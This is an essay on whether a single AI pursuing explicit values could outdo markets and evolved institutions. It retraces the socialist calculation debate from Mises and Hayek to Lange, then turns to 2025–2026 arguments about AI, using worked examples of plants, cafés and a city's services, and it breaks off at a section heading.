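# Can one AI with specified values match the knowledge dispersed across evolved institutions?

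## The question and the debate it comes from

The socialist calculation debate is a century-old argument among economists over whether a planned economy can allocate resources rationally without market prices. Advanced AI raises the related but wider question of whether one AI pursuing an explicit statement of what people value could do better than markets, legal traditions, customs and other *evolved institutions*. These institutions developed through long trial and selection, and nobody designed them as a whole. The answer depends partly on how much the AI could know about the world. It also depends on how much the AI, or the people who build it, could know about values, since an AI that knew enough about the world might still be wrong about values.

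### What a city's AI would need

Suppose a city of a million people handed its housing, transport and care to one AI. The AI would assign public flats, set bus routes and timetables, and decide which carer visits each housebound resident and for how long.

The AI would need facts about resources and circumstances. Some are already in databases, such as the number of vacant flats or the age of each bus, but many are not. A driver knows which underpass floods after an hour of rain, and a tenant knows that her neighbour stays indoors after dark because the stairwell light has failed. Economists call knowledge that exists only in fragments held by many people *dispersed knowledge*. Some of it is also *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced carer may watch a man get up from his chair and think he will fall before long, but be unable to say why.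 Some of what the AI would need is not yet known to anyone. The city learns whether residents would use a shared van at two in the morning by running one. This is *discovery*, the creation of knowledge that nobody had beforehand, through trial, exchange or competition.

It would also need aims by which to rank outcomes. Suppose the budget can cover either a commute ten minutes shorter for 5,000 people or a second daily visit for 80 housebound people. Even with complete information about all 5,080, someone would still have to supply a ranking, or a way of arriving at one.

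The remaining task is computation, which means finding the plan that best meets the aims among those the facts allow. In symbols, it is the search for the x in F with the highest W(x), where F is the set of plans the facts allow and W(x) is plan x's score under the aims. The choices interact. For example, moving a family closer to the hospital frees a flat, changes the load on a bus line and may lengthen a carer's round. With only 50 vacant flats and 50 waiting households, there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to pair them, though a good algorithm need not try each one.

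Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, opened with nearly the same division. He wrote that if a planner has all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic". Economists had already worked out that under the best plan, moving an hour's labour or a litre of fuel from one use to another would never gain more than it loses. Hayek objected that no society ever starts with a planner who has all this knowledge.

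The line between facts and aims blurs for people's preferences. An AI could learn that a tenant would rather have a garden than a lift, since that is a fact about her. But no amount of data about her and her neighbour settles how much her garden should count against the neighbour's lift. A market settles it by what each of them can and will pay, without anyone stating the rule, so a rich tenant's wish counts for more than a poor one's. The city's AI would need some rule of its own for weighing their wishes.

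### The debate from 1920 to 2026

Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that if the state owns every mine and machine, nobody trades them, so they have no prices, and that without those prices a planner cannot tell a cheap method of production from a wasteful one. He was replying to Otto Neurath, who ran a planning office in Munich just after the First World War (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2024).

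The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could set prices and correct them by trial and error. Many economists thought this settled the dispute. In a 1948 survey, Abram Bergson found Mises's argument, on one reading at least, "without much force" (quoted in Denis 2014, *Economic calculation*). By then Hayek had moved the dispute to dispersed knowledge, arguing that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and that no single authority can collect them.

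Computers made central planning seem more feasible. In October 1961, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of Soviet scientists proposed a countrywide network of computer centres to optimise the economy. The most ambitious version was the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov's OGAS project, which began in 1962 and was refused funding in 1970, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the computing would have worked. Lange was confident that computers could do the job. In his 1960s essay *The Computer and the Market*, he proposed to put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second".

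The Soviet collapse swung opinion back towards Mises and Hayek. The debate revived in 2025 and 2026, this time over AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that a system that both processes information on a vast scale and codifies tacit knowledge could erode the old advantages of decentralisation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the source of this summary, opposes their view and holds that much of the relevant knowledge arises only through competition.

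### What the economists took as given

Nearly all of this concerns two of the three needs, facts and computation. In the 1930s Lange faced a computational objection from Hayek and the English economist Lionel Robbins, who had said that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. Hayek's 1945 argument was about facts. Mises's argument covers some of both, since a price is information about scarcity and also the common unit that makes calculation possible.

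Mises openly set aside the question of aims. He treated how the planning body would "articulate and represent the communal will" as a secondary matter, to be left to a dictator or a majority vote. He granted that the administration might know exactly which goods people needed most. In his example, a socialist society can easily decide by the will of those concerned whether it wants 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. The difficulty comes when it must then decide, for example, whether to build a new railway and along which route. That depends on whether the railway would save more in transport than it would use in iron, coal, labour and machines, and without prices there is no common unit in which to add these up.

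Lange started from the same place. As Gomes (2022), in *Oskar Lange’s Economics and the Socialist Economy*, reconstructs the argument of 1936, the planners already have a scale of preferences and know what resources they have; what they lack is the set of prices that fits the two together. Thirty years later Lange's planners begin by "setting up an objective function", a formula that gives each possible plan a score, and his example is the growth of national income over some period. Why national income, and who chose it, the essay leaves alone. (Lange did notice that wants move. A television industry, he remarked, creates the demand for television sets. But he drew from this only that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment.)

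Later writers in Mises's tradition describe the debate in similar terms. Israel Kirzner (1988) saw it as a dispute about whether planners can take proper account of scarce resources "in the light of consumer preference rankings". Boettke and colleagues say they assess socialism's means without disputing its ends.

Hayek's own statement of the problem contains one large exception. He wrote that resources have to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", which makes the aims as dispersed as the facts. Hayek did not need to dwell on this, because in a market each buyer ranks his own ends and nobody has to write the rankings down. Mises came close to the same point with the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. Someone calculating the profit from the waterworks can count the beauty of the falls only as lost tourist income. Mises thought this harmless,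 because once "we" see clearly how highly we value beauty, nothing stops us from taking it into account. That may be right for a single landowner, but if half of a city's residents want the falls and half want the water, they have no shared valuation for a planner to consult.

### What the AI version adds

The city's AI cannot take its aims as given in this way, because someone has to put them into the system. A *value specification* is an explicit statement of what an AI should aim at, such as an objective function like Lange's, a set of principles, or a procedure for working out the aims. An *indirect specification* gives a way of finding out what people value instead of listing the values. "Keep the average journey under thirty minutes and visit every housebound resident daily" is a direct specification. "Weigh transport against care as a random sample of residents would after a week of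 hearings" is indirect, and the hard part becomes designing the hearings and guessing what the sample would conclude.

Most specifications also rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. National income stands in for prosperity, and a count of completed visits would stand in for good care. Markets use proxies too. According to Cosmos Institute, Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute complain that firms sell hours, subscriptions and engagement when customers want some benefit in their lives. So the use of proxies does not by itself count against the AI. The two arrangements have to be compared on how badly their proxies mislead and how quickly people can replace them.

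Errors about aims are also harder to see. Under Lange's scheme, as Gomes points out, a wrong price shows up as a shortage or a glut, and the board can correct it. Similarly, if the city's AI misjudges how many buses are needed, people wait at the stops. But if it gives too little weight to the companionship a carer provides, every scheduled visit still takes place, no queue forms, and the reports look good. Residents may complain or vote, but that helps only if someone can still change the specification.

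### One system or many, one set of values or many

People often conflate how many systems make the decisions with how many value specifications those systems follow. Either number can be one or many, whatever the other is, which gives four arrangements.

| | One value specification | Many value specifications |
|---|---|---|
| One deciding system | A single city AI scores every plan on one welfare index | A single city AI runs each district by that district's own charter |
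| Many deciding systems | A million copies of one model, one per household, all use the same index | Competing AI agents each follow the instructions of the residents who chose them |

Lange's planning board, with its objective function, fits the single index, but his 1936 proposal is closer to the million copies. Under that proposal, as Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises describes it, the managers of enterprises draw up their own production plans but all follow the same rule, which is to keep costs as low as possible and produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals its price. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has something like the single AI with many charters in mind when he says that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans" (as quoted by Cosmos Institute). Klingefjord and Edelman's own proposal fits the competing agents,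 since it calls for voluntary AI intermediaries that pool consumers, judge whether a supplier has benefited them, and bargain on their behalf.

A single model can respect many values without much technical difficulty. It takes a district's charter as part of its input and decides differently under different charters, much as one judge can apply the law of two countries. The difficulty arises when charters conflict over a shared decision. Suppose a bus line crosses two districts, and one charter puts quiet streets first while the other puts frequent service first. The AI now needs a rule for trading one off against the other. If W₁ to Wₙ are the scores that n charters give to a plan, the system has to combine them into one ranking, G(W₁, …, Wₙ), and G is itself a value specification. It may be a modest one ("take turns", or "change nothing unless both agree"), but somebody has to choose it.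 Competing agents also need a procedure for settling disputes when their residents want different things from the same street, which is why a *pluralistic design* means many AIs serving different people and communities under shared rules. In practice, the two designs differ in how much the common rules decide and who can change them.

The million copies have the opposite combination, dispersed knowledge and uniform values. Each copy talks to one household and learns about the damp wall and the grandmother who will not use the lift, so the arrangement could draw on a great deal of local knowledge without sending all of it to a centre. But it adds no diversity of values. If the shared index counts completed visits and ignores company, every copy makes the same mistake, and no neighbouring copy ranks things differently enough to expose it. A factual mistake about one household, by contrast,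 mostly harms that household. An argument that many local AIs would solve Hayek's problem can therefore be right about facts and still leave the aims as centralised as they were under Lange's board.

Three more terms describe who holds power over such systems. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The city's AI is not a singleton as long as the council can switch it off and residents can move away, but a million copies acting together as one agency could become one. *Polycentric governance* is rule-making by many overlapping authorities, none of which is supreme in everything. For example, a transport board, a national housing law and a tenants' association may all set rules for the same estate. *Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or rules can no longer be corrected. A singleton makes lock-in easier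 to reach, but competing systems could also reach it if they all depended on a shared rule that none of them could amend.

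## The case that no central body can hold the knowledge

Mises, Hayek and their followers argued that even an honest and hard-working planning body could not get the facts it needed. They added new reasons over more than sixty years, and a capable AI might invalidate some of those reasons but not others.

### Goods that nobody sells

Mises allowed that a socialist state could have money and prices for consumer goods. Citizens would receive coupons for these goods and trade what they did not want. If one cigar came to exchange for five cigarettes, the administration would learn something about what people want and could adjust production to match. But coal, lathes and blast furnaces would have no prices, because the state would never sell them.

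The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that consumers who value goods thereby also value the means of producing them, so the value of a lathe follows from the value of the chairs it helps to make. Hayek answered that the lathe's value also depends on conditions of supply, such as how many lathes there are and how easily other machines could replace them. A mind could work out the lathe's value from consumers' wishes only if it already knew all of these conditions at once.

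Another reply is that a state's coal syndicate could perhaps sell to its iron syndicate, just as the departments of a large firm keep separate accounts and charge each other for materials. Mises disagreed. He argued that the departments' accounts are meaningful only because they use prices formed outside the firm, in dealings between different owners. State enterprises in a market economy have the same advantage, since they buy at market prices and can copy improvements from private firms at home or abroad.

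Mises allowed one exception, which was that if nothing ever changed, a socialist state could in principle take over the production pattern of the market economy it replaced and repeat it forever. No real economy is static, and Mises added that the move to socialism would itself change incomes and therefore what people buy.

### The price of tin

Hayek argued that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and that the knowledge people use to adapt is mostly particular and short-lived. A shipper, for example, earns his living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and a factory keeps running because somebody finds a second supplier on the morning the first one fails to deliver. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because a statistician counting resources has to lump together items that differ in location or quality,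 and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and he used tin to show how little they may need to know. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. A canning firm does not need to know which happened, or where, only that tin now costs more compared with the other things it could use. Some users switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer and more expensive, so users of the substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

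Hayek also conceded that even a single mind with all the data would not rework the whole plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number showing how much depends on having a little more of it, and adjust the plan by those numbers. So a central planner, including an AI, would want something like prices too, and the question is whether it could get them without a market.

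### Two plants and 90 units

A small example shows what prices can do and what they leave unexplained. Suppose two plants must make 90 units between them. Making q units costs the first plant q² and the second plant 2q². A planner who thinks the plants are alike tells each to make 45. The first spends 2,025 and the second 4,050, for a total of 6,075. This is wasteful because the last unit costs about 90 in the first plant and about 180 in the second.

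Suppose each plant can sell whatever it makes at a price p, and expands until one more unit would cost more than p. At output q, one more unit costs about 2q in the first plant and 4q in the second (the derivatives of q² and 2q²). So the first plant makes p/2 units and the second makes p/4, for a total of 3p/4, which equals 90 when p is 120. The first plant then makes 60 units at a cost of 3,600 and the second makes 30 at a cost of 1,800. The total cost is 5,400, one ninth less than under the planner's guess, and neither manager had to know anything about the other plant.

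This does not refute planning, because a planning board could announce the price of 120 itself, without seeing the cost curves. If it began at 100, the plants would offer 50 and 25 units, which is 15 too few. At 140 they would offer 70 and 35, which is 15 too many. After a few rounds the board would settle on 120 through the trial and error that Lange proposed.

The economist Craig Pirrong, in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, points out that the way American electricity grid operators already work resembles Lange's scheme. Generators submit offers by location and time of day, sometimes for five-minute intervals, and the operator's optimising software selects which generators run. The computation is central, but it uses offers that come from the companies that own the power stations.

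Lange's board would do as well as a market if it only had to coordinate two plants with known and stable costs. The disagreement is over where the cost curves come from.

### Where the cost curves come from

Mises's answer starts from the fact that the expression q² stands for a sum of money. If the first plant uses mainly coal and the second mainly labour, nobody can say that the second costs twice as much without a price for coal and a wage for labour. So the board has to find a price for every input as well as for the product. Lange accepted this, and his board sets all input prices. But a change in one input's price shifts the cost curves of every plant that uses it, and the board has to keep searching for the right prices while conditions change.

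For Hayek, a cost curve also depended on how well the plant was managed. He observed that firms with the same technical facilities produce at very different costs, and that just keeping costs from rising takes much of a manager's energy. On this view, 2q² describes the costs that the second plant's manager and staff achieved this month. A less attentive manager with the same machines might have costs of 3q².

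Some of what the staff know is tacit. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues and movements while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on muscular adjustments he could not describe, and he would lose his balance if he attended wholly to them. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, researchers showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. A board that sent such people a questionnaire would get false answers even though they were trying to help.

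Polanyi's claim is narrower than some uses of it suggest. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that people can observe cues in themselves once somebody has pointed them out. His argument shows that a skilled worker cannot report everything he knows, but leaves open whether an outsider who watched him closely could recover it. Polanyi thought motion studies always remain incomplete, because a learner who has mastered all the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together. But he was thinking of human learners and instructors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, treat powerful AI as able to codify such knowledge, and only tests can settle how much of it AI can codify.

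Some cost curves do not exist yet. Suppose the second plant's manager tries a new method that lowers his costs to q². The best plan is now 45 units at each plant, which happens to be the even split the planner guessed, and the price is 90. The total cost falls from 5,400 to 4,050. That saving of 1,350 is twice what the right price originally saved over the planner's guess. No report on either plant from the month before would have contained the new curve, because nobody had tried the method.

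This is what Hayek meant by discovery in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He said competition is useful only because nobody can predict its results, just as a sporting contest would make no sense if everyone knew in advance who would win. Competition also works partly by disappointing people. In the example, the first plant does nothing wrong, yet its profit falls from 3,600 to 2,025 when its rival improves. Hayek granted that a society could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available in one place for a computer to use, and denied only that anyone had a way to get it there.

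### Not knowing what to look for

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, argues that a planner cannot rely on planned search to find better methods, because a search can fill only the gaps that the searcher knows about. In his example, someone looks for the telephone number of a person he wants to speak to. He may search efficiently and still waste his time, because she is already in the room or is the wrong person to ask. Kirzner thinks a central planner is worse placed than an individual, since the relevant facts are scattered among strangers and the planner has little idea which facts exist or who holds them.

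Kirzner thought market prices help solve this even when they are wrong, because wrong prices leave profits for whoever notices the mistake. Prices coordinate everyone smoothly only when markets are close to balance, and they may not be, because knowledge is scattered. If the second plant's manager brings his costs down while the price is still 120, he can make 60 units and double his profit from 1,800 to 3,600, which gives him a reason to stay alert for methods that nobody asked him to find.

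Cosmos Institute retells another of Kirzner's examples. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles and a container in her kitchen and knew all the facts she needed, but it had not occurred to her to use them. An AI with a complete inventory of every kitchen might also fail to think of the toy.

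The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who had attended Hayek's classes in London and Mises's seminar in Geneva, replied to Kirzner with the Scottish verdict of "not proven". He wrote that firms and individuals also act on incomplete and mistaken information, and that there are well-developed theories of how to decide and search under uncertainty. He also saw no proof of Kirzner's claim that competition between firms finds the right amount of central planning, since a merger may bring monopoly instead of efficiency. Unrecognised ignorance exists in markets too, so Kirzner's case depends on showing that rivalry and profit expose it faster than one body's own searches would. Hurwicz's reply does not show that a planner would notice as much as many rival owners do.

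### The argument applied to AI

APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu asked that year whether AI undermines the main argument against central planning. Pirrong replied to him in a post. He says AI might use a person's income and past purchases to predict which car she will buy, but how she weighs extra leisure against extra income is private and may change from day to day. Employees also know a great deal that their employers do not, and firms design accounting systems and pay schemes partly to draw out that knowledge. Pirrong asks why a central AI would find it easy to obtain such knowledge when firms find it hard to get from their own staff.

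Sandbu suggests that AI could learn what people want and what things cost by collecting prices from vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong's best point is that those transactions stop if AI takes over the allocation of resources. Transactions in consumer goods could continue, since Mises's socialist state and Lange's both let people trade or buy them freely, and an AI could also offer people choices and record what they pick. But transactions in producer goods such as coal and lathes would stop, and there the objection is Mises's argument in a new form. The AI could use old data for a while. Mises expected the same of a socialist economy, which he thought would rely on remembered market methods until conditions had changed too much for them to fit.

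The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer wants to assemble data from every business on Earth. In *Markets and Machines*, the economist Peter Boettke and his coauthor Giguère (2026) respond to such proposals by arguing that a price is an output of exchange, so the knowledge in it does not exist until people bargain. This seems right about some of that knowledge and overstated about the rest. When lithium becomes scarce, the state of the mines and the size of the battery orders are facts before anyone trades, and an AI might learn them directly. But it could not look up a substitute for lithium that nobody has yet had a reason to search for.

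Cosmos Institute puts more weight on judgement. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time on a loan. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but could not list these cues. A model could train on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and that decision already draws on the judgement the model is supposed to acquire. Cosmos Institute concedes that driving once seemed to need skill that people couldn't put into words and that machines now drive well, but replies that driving is physically constrained and that AI still falters in complicated social games. That last claim describes AI when the essay was written, and better machines could make it false.

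The essay's example of discovery is the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched one anyway in 1979. The surveys were a poor guide because the product itself created part of the demand. The case is good evidence that somebody has to try things, but weaker evidence against central decisions, since Morita made this one centrally and overruled most of his company. However, he risked only Sony's money, and rival firms remained free to make a different choice.

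The argument also has supporters inside the AI industry. In July 2026 the company Thinking Machines, citing Hayek, wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes the passage from the *Wall Street Journal* and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison is unfair because AI adds more than faster arithmetic. It can read a driver's report about a flooded underpass or watch a carer at work.

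Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, makes a different distinction, between computing with data and judging which trade-offs are worth making. She concludes that AI cannot make those judgments without human input, because people's preferences determine the value of what is given up when a resource is used. Part of her argument is about aims, and a planner who accepts that part can still ask people what they prefer or let them choose.

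### The Soviet record

Hayek admitted in his 1968 lecture that nobody can directly test how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because an observer who already knew the facts would not need competition to find them. He said evidence can show at most whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that do not. The empirical case therefore depends heavily on comparisons with the Soviet Union.

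Yuri Maltsev, who worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in the late 1980s, writes in his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. By the government's own statistics, 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that a fully balanced and detailed plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years, with the help of computers. Maltsev, a committed opponent of socialism, presents all this as proof that Mises was right.

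The figures fit Mises and Hayek, but they also fit other explanations. Official statisticians had listed the missing goods, so the authorities knew about the shortages. Lange's board would have raised the prices of those goods until demand fell and plants made more. The Soviet state did not do so, which may reflect politics or weak incentives as much as ignorance. Maltsev also describes a rule that set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so it earned more by spending more. Planners could have seen that flaw without any dispersed knowledge.

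Farming may be better evidence. According to Econlib's *Notes on Hayek’s The Use of Knowledge in Society*, some economists who studied planned economies thought these economies failed worst in agriculture. We would expect this if Hayek is right, since soil and weather differ from field to field and farmers must constantly make small adjustments. But Soviet planners also took peasants' land by force, so a farmer might have known exactly what a field needed but had little reason to do it.

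Lack of knowledge does not explain the worst disaster in Soviet farming, the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation. Better data or a better computer could have made that policy more effective. An AI that completely solved Hayek's problem would therefore offer no protection against a ruler with Stalin's aims.

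The Soviet record is unclear even as a test of knowledge alone, because both sides can fit it to their view. Mises wrote that under socialism there could be "no economy whatsoever", yet the Soviet economy ran for decades, and Jacek Kochanowicz writes in his introduction to the same edition that for a time it seemed to work well, at least to its rulers. Mises's defenders can answer that Soviet planners had foreign markets to learn from, so his claim about pure socialism was never tested. The record is strong evidence that Soviet institutions used resources badly, and moderate evidence that missing knowledge was one of the reasons. It is much weaker evidence about what a planner could do with machines that nobody had in 1989.

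### Amount and kind

Several steps of the argument concern how much information a central body can collect and process. Relevant facts are spread across many people and change quickly, and millions of prices depend on each other. Fedorenko's joke about 30,000 years concerns the amount of information, and Hayek's objection to statistics largely does too. Hayek objected that statistics lump unlike things together, but a system able to read every driver's report separately would not have to do that. Acemoglu, however, reads the objection as implying that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with dispersed information.

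Mises's obstacle to planning seems to be one of kind rather than amount, because the prices of capital goods do not exist without exchange. Hayek weakens this argument by conceding that a mind with all the underlying facts could work out equivalent numbers. The obstacle then becomes getting the facts, which is partly a matter of amount. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle, and quotes Hayek admitting that a planner's calculation of prices is not "logically contradictory". Martinelli tries to supply the missing proof by arguing that planning needs agents who set themselves new goals, as entrepreneurs do, and that neither AI nor a public body can be such an agent, so the conclusion depends on a premise about what AI can become.

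As long as knowledge has to be put into words, Polanyi's argument identifies a kind of knowledge that a central body cannot acquire, however much information it collects. If cameras and sensors can recover a skill that its owner cannot describe, the question becomes partly how much observation is enough.

Discovery is a different kind of problem, however powerful the machine, because data about the present can't include the result of a trial that nobody has run, and a search won't cover a gap that nobody suspects. An AI could run its own trials, as the city does when it sends out a van at two in the morning. But it would have to come up with trials as varied as those of many rival owners, and stop the failures as promptly as owners do when they are losing their own money.

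## The case that one capable AI could know enough and aim well

Lange designed his planning board to work without most of the knowledge that Hayek thought it lacked. Some people who now expect AI to make central control workable want to give the centre that knowledge.

### A board that posts prices

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Lange left a good deal to markets. By Hayek's account in *Individualism and Economic Order*, people would choose their own jobs and spend their incomes as they liked, and ordinary bargaining would set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The planning board would set the other prices. It would periodically issue a list of prices for every means of production except labour, and managers would have to treat those prices as fixed when deciding what to make and how.

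If the steel mills then want more coal than the mines offer at the listed price, the board raises the price, and if coal piles up, the board lowers it. Lange thought this would lead to the right prices even if the first prices were random. As with the two plants, the board never has to see a cost curve. But it must let everyone buy and sell as much as they like at the listed price, because a manager on a coal ration can't tell from the price what coal is worth to anyone else.

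In his 1940 reply, Hayek granted that trial and error could find the right prices if conditions stayed roughly the same, but he thought it would cope badly with constant change. The board could act only after managers had reported a change and officials had checked the reports, so its prices would always come late. It would also have to price goods by broad class. A steel beam in the next yard would then cost the same as one a week's journey away, and no manager would have a reason to hunt for a local bargain or to pay extra to end a sudden shortage. Customers order ships, buildings and much machinery one at a time, often after inviting bids. To price these, the board would have to go through every bidder's calculations, which would mean doing the entrepreneur's job itself.

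The complaints about delay and broad classes are largely about the limits of human clerks. Electricity grid operators already avoid both problems, and an AI that read every order as it came in could avoid them for steel beams. The single ship is a harder case because, although an AI could read twelve shipyards' bids in a second, each bid rests on somebody's guess about how the work will go, and the yards have reasons to distort their guesses. Hayek called the size of the gap between posted prices and market prices "a matter of practical judgment", so this part of his case gets weaker as machines improve.

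According to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, Lange received Hayek's article in the summer of 1940 and promised a reply by the autumn, but answered the argument only a quarter of a century later. When a publisher invited him in 1945 to revise his book on socialism, he eventually declined because it was too far from what he now believed. Kowalik thinks he had probably moved towards a mixed economy with a full market mechanism. Lange therefore seems to have lost confidence for a while in his scheme for planning by posted prices, the best known of its kind, before computers gave him a new argument for planning.

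### The market as a slow computer

The new argument was that a market is itself a machine for solving equations, and that it solves them poorly. Lange pointed to the "cobweb" cycles that economists see in some markets, where each correction overshoots. Suppose buyers will take 120 − p tonnes of potatoes at price p, and farmers harvest 1.4p tonnes if last year's price was p. A price of 50 balances supply and demand at 70 tonnes. But if the price is 55 one year, farmers grow 77 tonnes the next year, which sell only at a price of 43. They then cut back to 60.2 tonnes and the price rises to 59.8, so they grow 83.7 tonnes and it falls to 36.3. The swings keep growing. A computer with both formulas can find the price of 50 before anyone plants.

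Lange added that each price change as a market moves toward balance makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist the next change. A computer can try thousands of prices without making anyone poorer.

He called markets old-fashioned but did not want to abolish them. He conceded that some problems were too big for any computer, and that actual sales of consumer goods would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. His larger claim was that computers could evaluate big investments in a way markets never had. Present prices reflect present conditions, but a big investment such as a railway changes those conditions. A planner with an objective function can judge the railway by calculating *shadow prices* for future years, each of which shows how much the objective would gain from one more unit of some resource.

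All this answers the objection from the 1930s that nobody could solve so many equations. It does little to answer Hayek's objection of 1945, because somebody still has to supply figures like the 120 and the 1.4. H. D. Dickinson, an English economist with a scheme much like Lange's, had already seen this problem. He still believed that a planner could solve the equations for the whole economy, which he put at "merely" two or three thousand, but he gave up on the method because the data were "continually changing", in words that Hayek quotes.

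Martin Sandbu's *Financial Times* article of August 2026 offers a way to get the numbers. In a passage that Streetwise Professor quotes, he suggests that AI could go beyond the information in prices and predict directly "who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". Lange wanted a machine to solve the equations, and Sandbu's would also fill them in. The extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) is more conditional than its headline. If AI fulfils even a portion of its promise, Sandbu writes there, it "might" lead back to the planned economy that people dreamt of in the 20th century. (INDEP is a network that promotes democratic economic planning.)

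The idea that predictions could beat prices has some merit, because a price conveys little information. The canning firm in Hayek's example learns that tin has become more expensive, but not whether it will stay expensive for a month or for ten years, which it needs to know before deciding whether to refit its factory for aluminium. If the cause were a flooded mine, a system with information about the flood and when the pumps would arrive could estimate how long tin would stay expensive. Futures markets supply some of this information, for a few goods. Prices also reflect only the wants that people can pay for, while Sandbu's list includes needs.

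Even the sceptical column from APG says AI might solve what it calls today's information problem, such as working out how many pairs of trousers and shoes people need and who can make them most efficiently. Its objection concerns products that nobody has tried yet. There is little experience to go on. In the early 1970s, according to the column, Chile's government tried to manage the economy from a control room in Santiago, using computers to gather information on factories and raw materials, but Pinochet's coup ended the experiment before anyone could learn much from it.

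### A headquarters and two cafés

A planner could know a great deal and still do worse than people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig try to specify when central control works better. Their model has a headquarters, H, and two local managers, M₁ and M₂. One of their examples is a café chain.

The model is about effort that no contract can specify. A manager can spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but nobody can write down in advance what she should learn. She bears the burden of this effort herself, so she will make only as much as her expected share of the gain justifies. That share depends on how well she could do if negotiations with H broke down, which depends on who owns the café.

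The parties first agree on ownership, then each chooses how much effort to make, and finally they divide the earnings by the *Shapley value*. Under this rule, each party receives the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, M₁ joins before H. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers can do nothing together without H, so M₁ then adds only what she could earn alone. In one order M₁ joins H while M₂ is still absent, and in the remaining two she comes last. Her return on a little more effort is therefore a weighted average of what that effort is worth when she is alone (weight 1/2), with H (1/6), and with both H and M₂ (1/3).

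Let v be what that extra effort is worth when she works with H and her own café. Two more numbers complete the model:

- α, the local autonomy, is the fraction of v that she could get without H. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ, the coordination gain, is at least 1. Her effort is worth λv when H directs both cafés together, for example because they share suppliers.

If she owns her café, the terms that depend on ownership come to v/6 + αv/2. If H owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but H brings two cafés to the bargain, so the terms come to λv/6. She therefore tries harder under central ownership when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership never weakens H's own incentive. Each party bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only part of the gain, so both tend to do too little, and stronger incentives raise total earnings. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so the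 condition guarantees that H should own the cafés only if joint direction raises the value of a manager's effort by more than 60 per cent.

The model has so far assumed that H can run the second café without its manager, which Hayek would deny. If what M₂ knows cannot leave her head, her café is worthless to H without her, and H brings M₁ no coordination gain by owning it. M₁'s terms are then v/6 under central ownership and remain v/6 + αv/2 under her own ownership. Local ownership is therefore better for any α above zero, however large λ is.

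The argument therefore depends on whether knowledge can be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to transfer it by digitising old records, learning skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns that no person could list. In their example, which is of the kind Hayek used, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which stock was spare and which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. They argue that sales data can now give Walmart's headquarters the advantage. Once a manager's knowledge can be transferred along with her café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

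### Many cafés and limited attention

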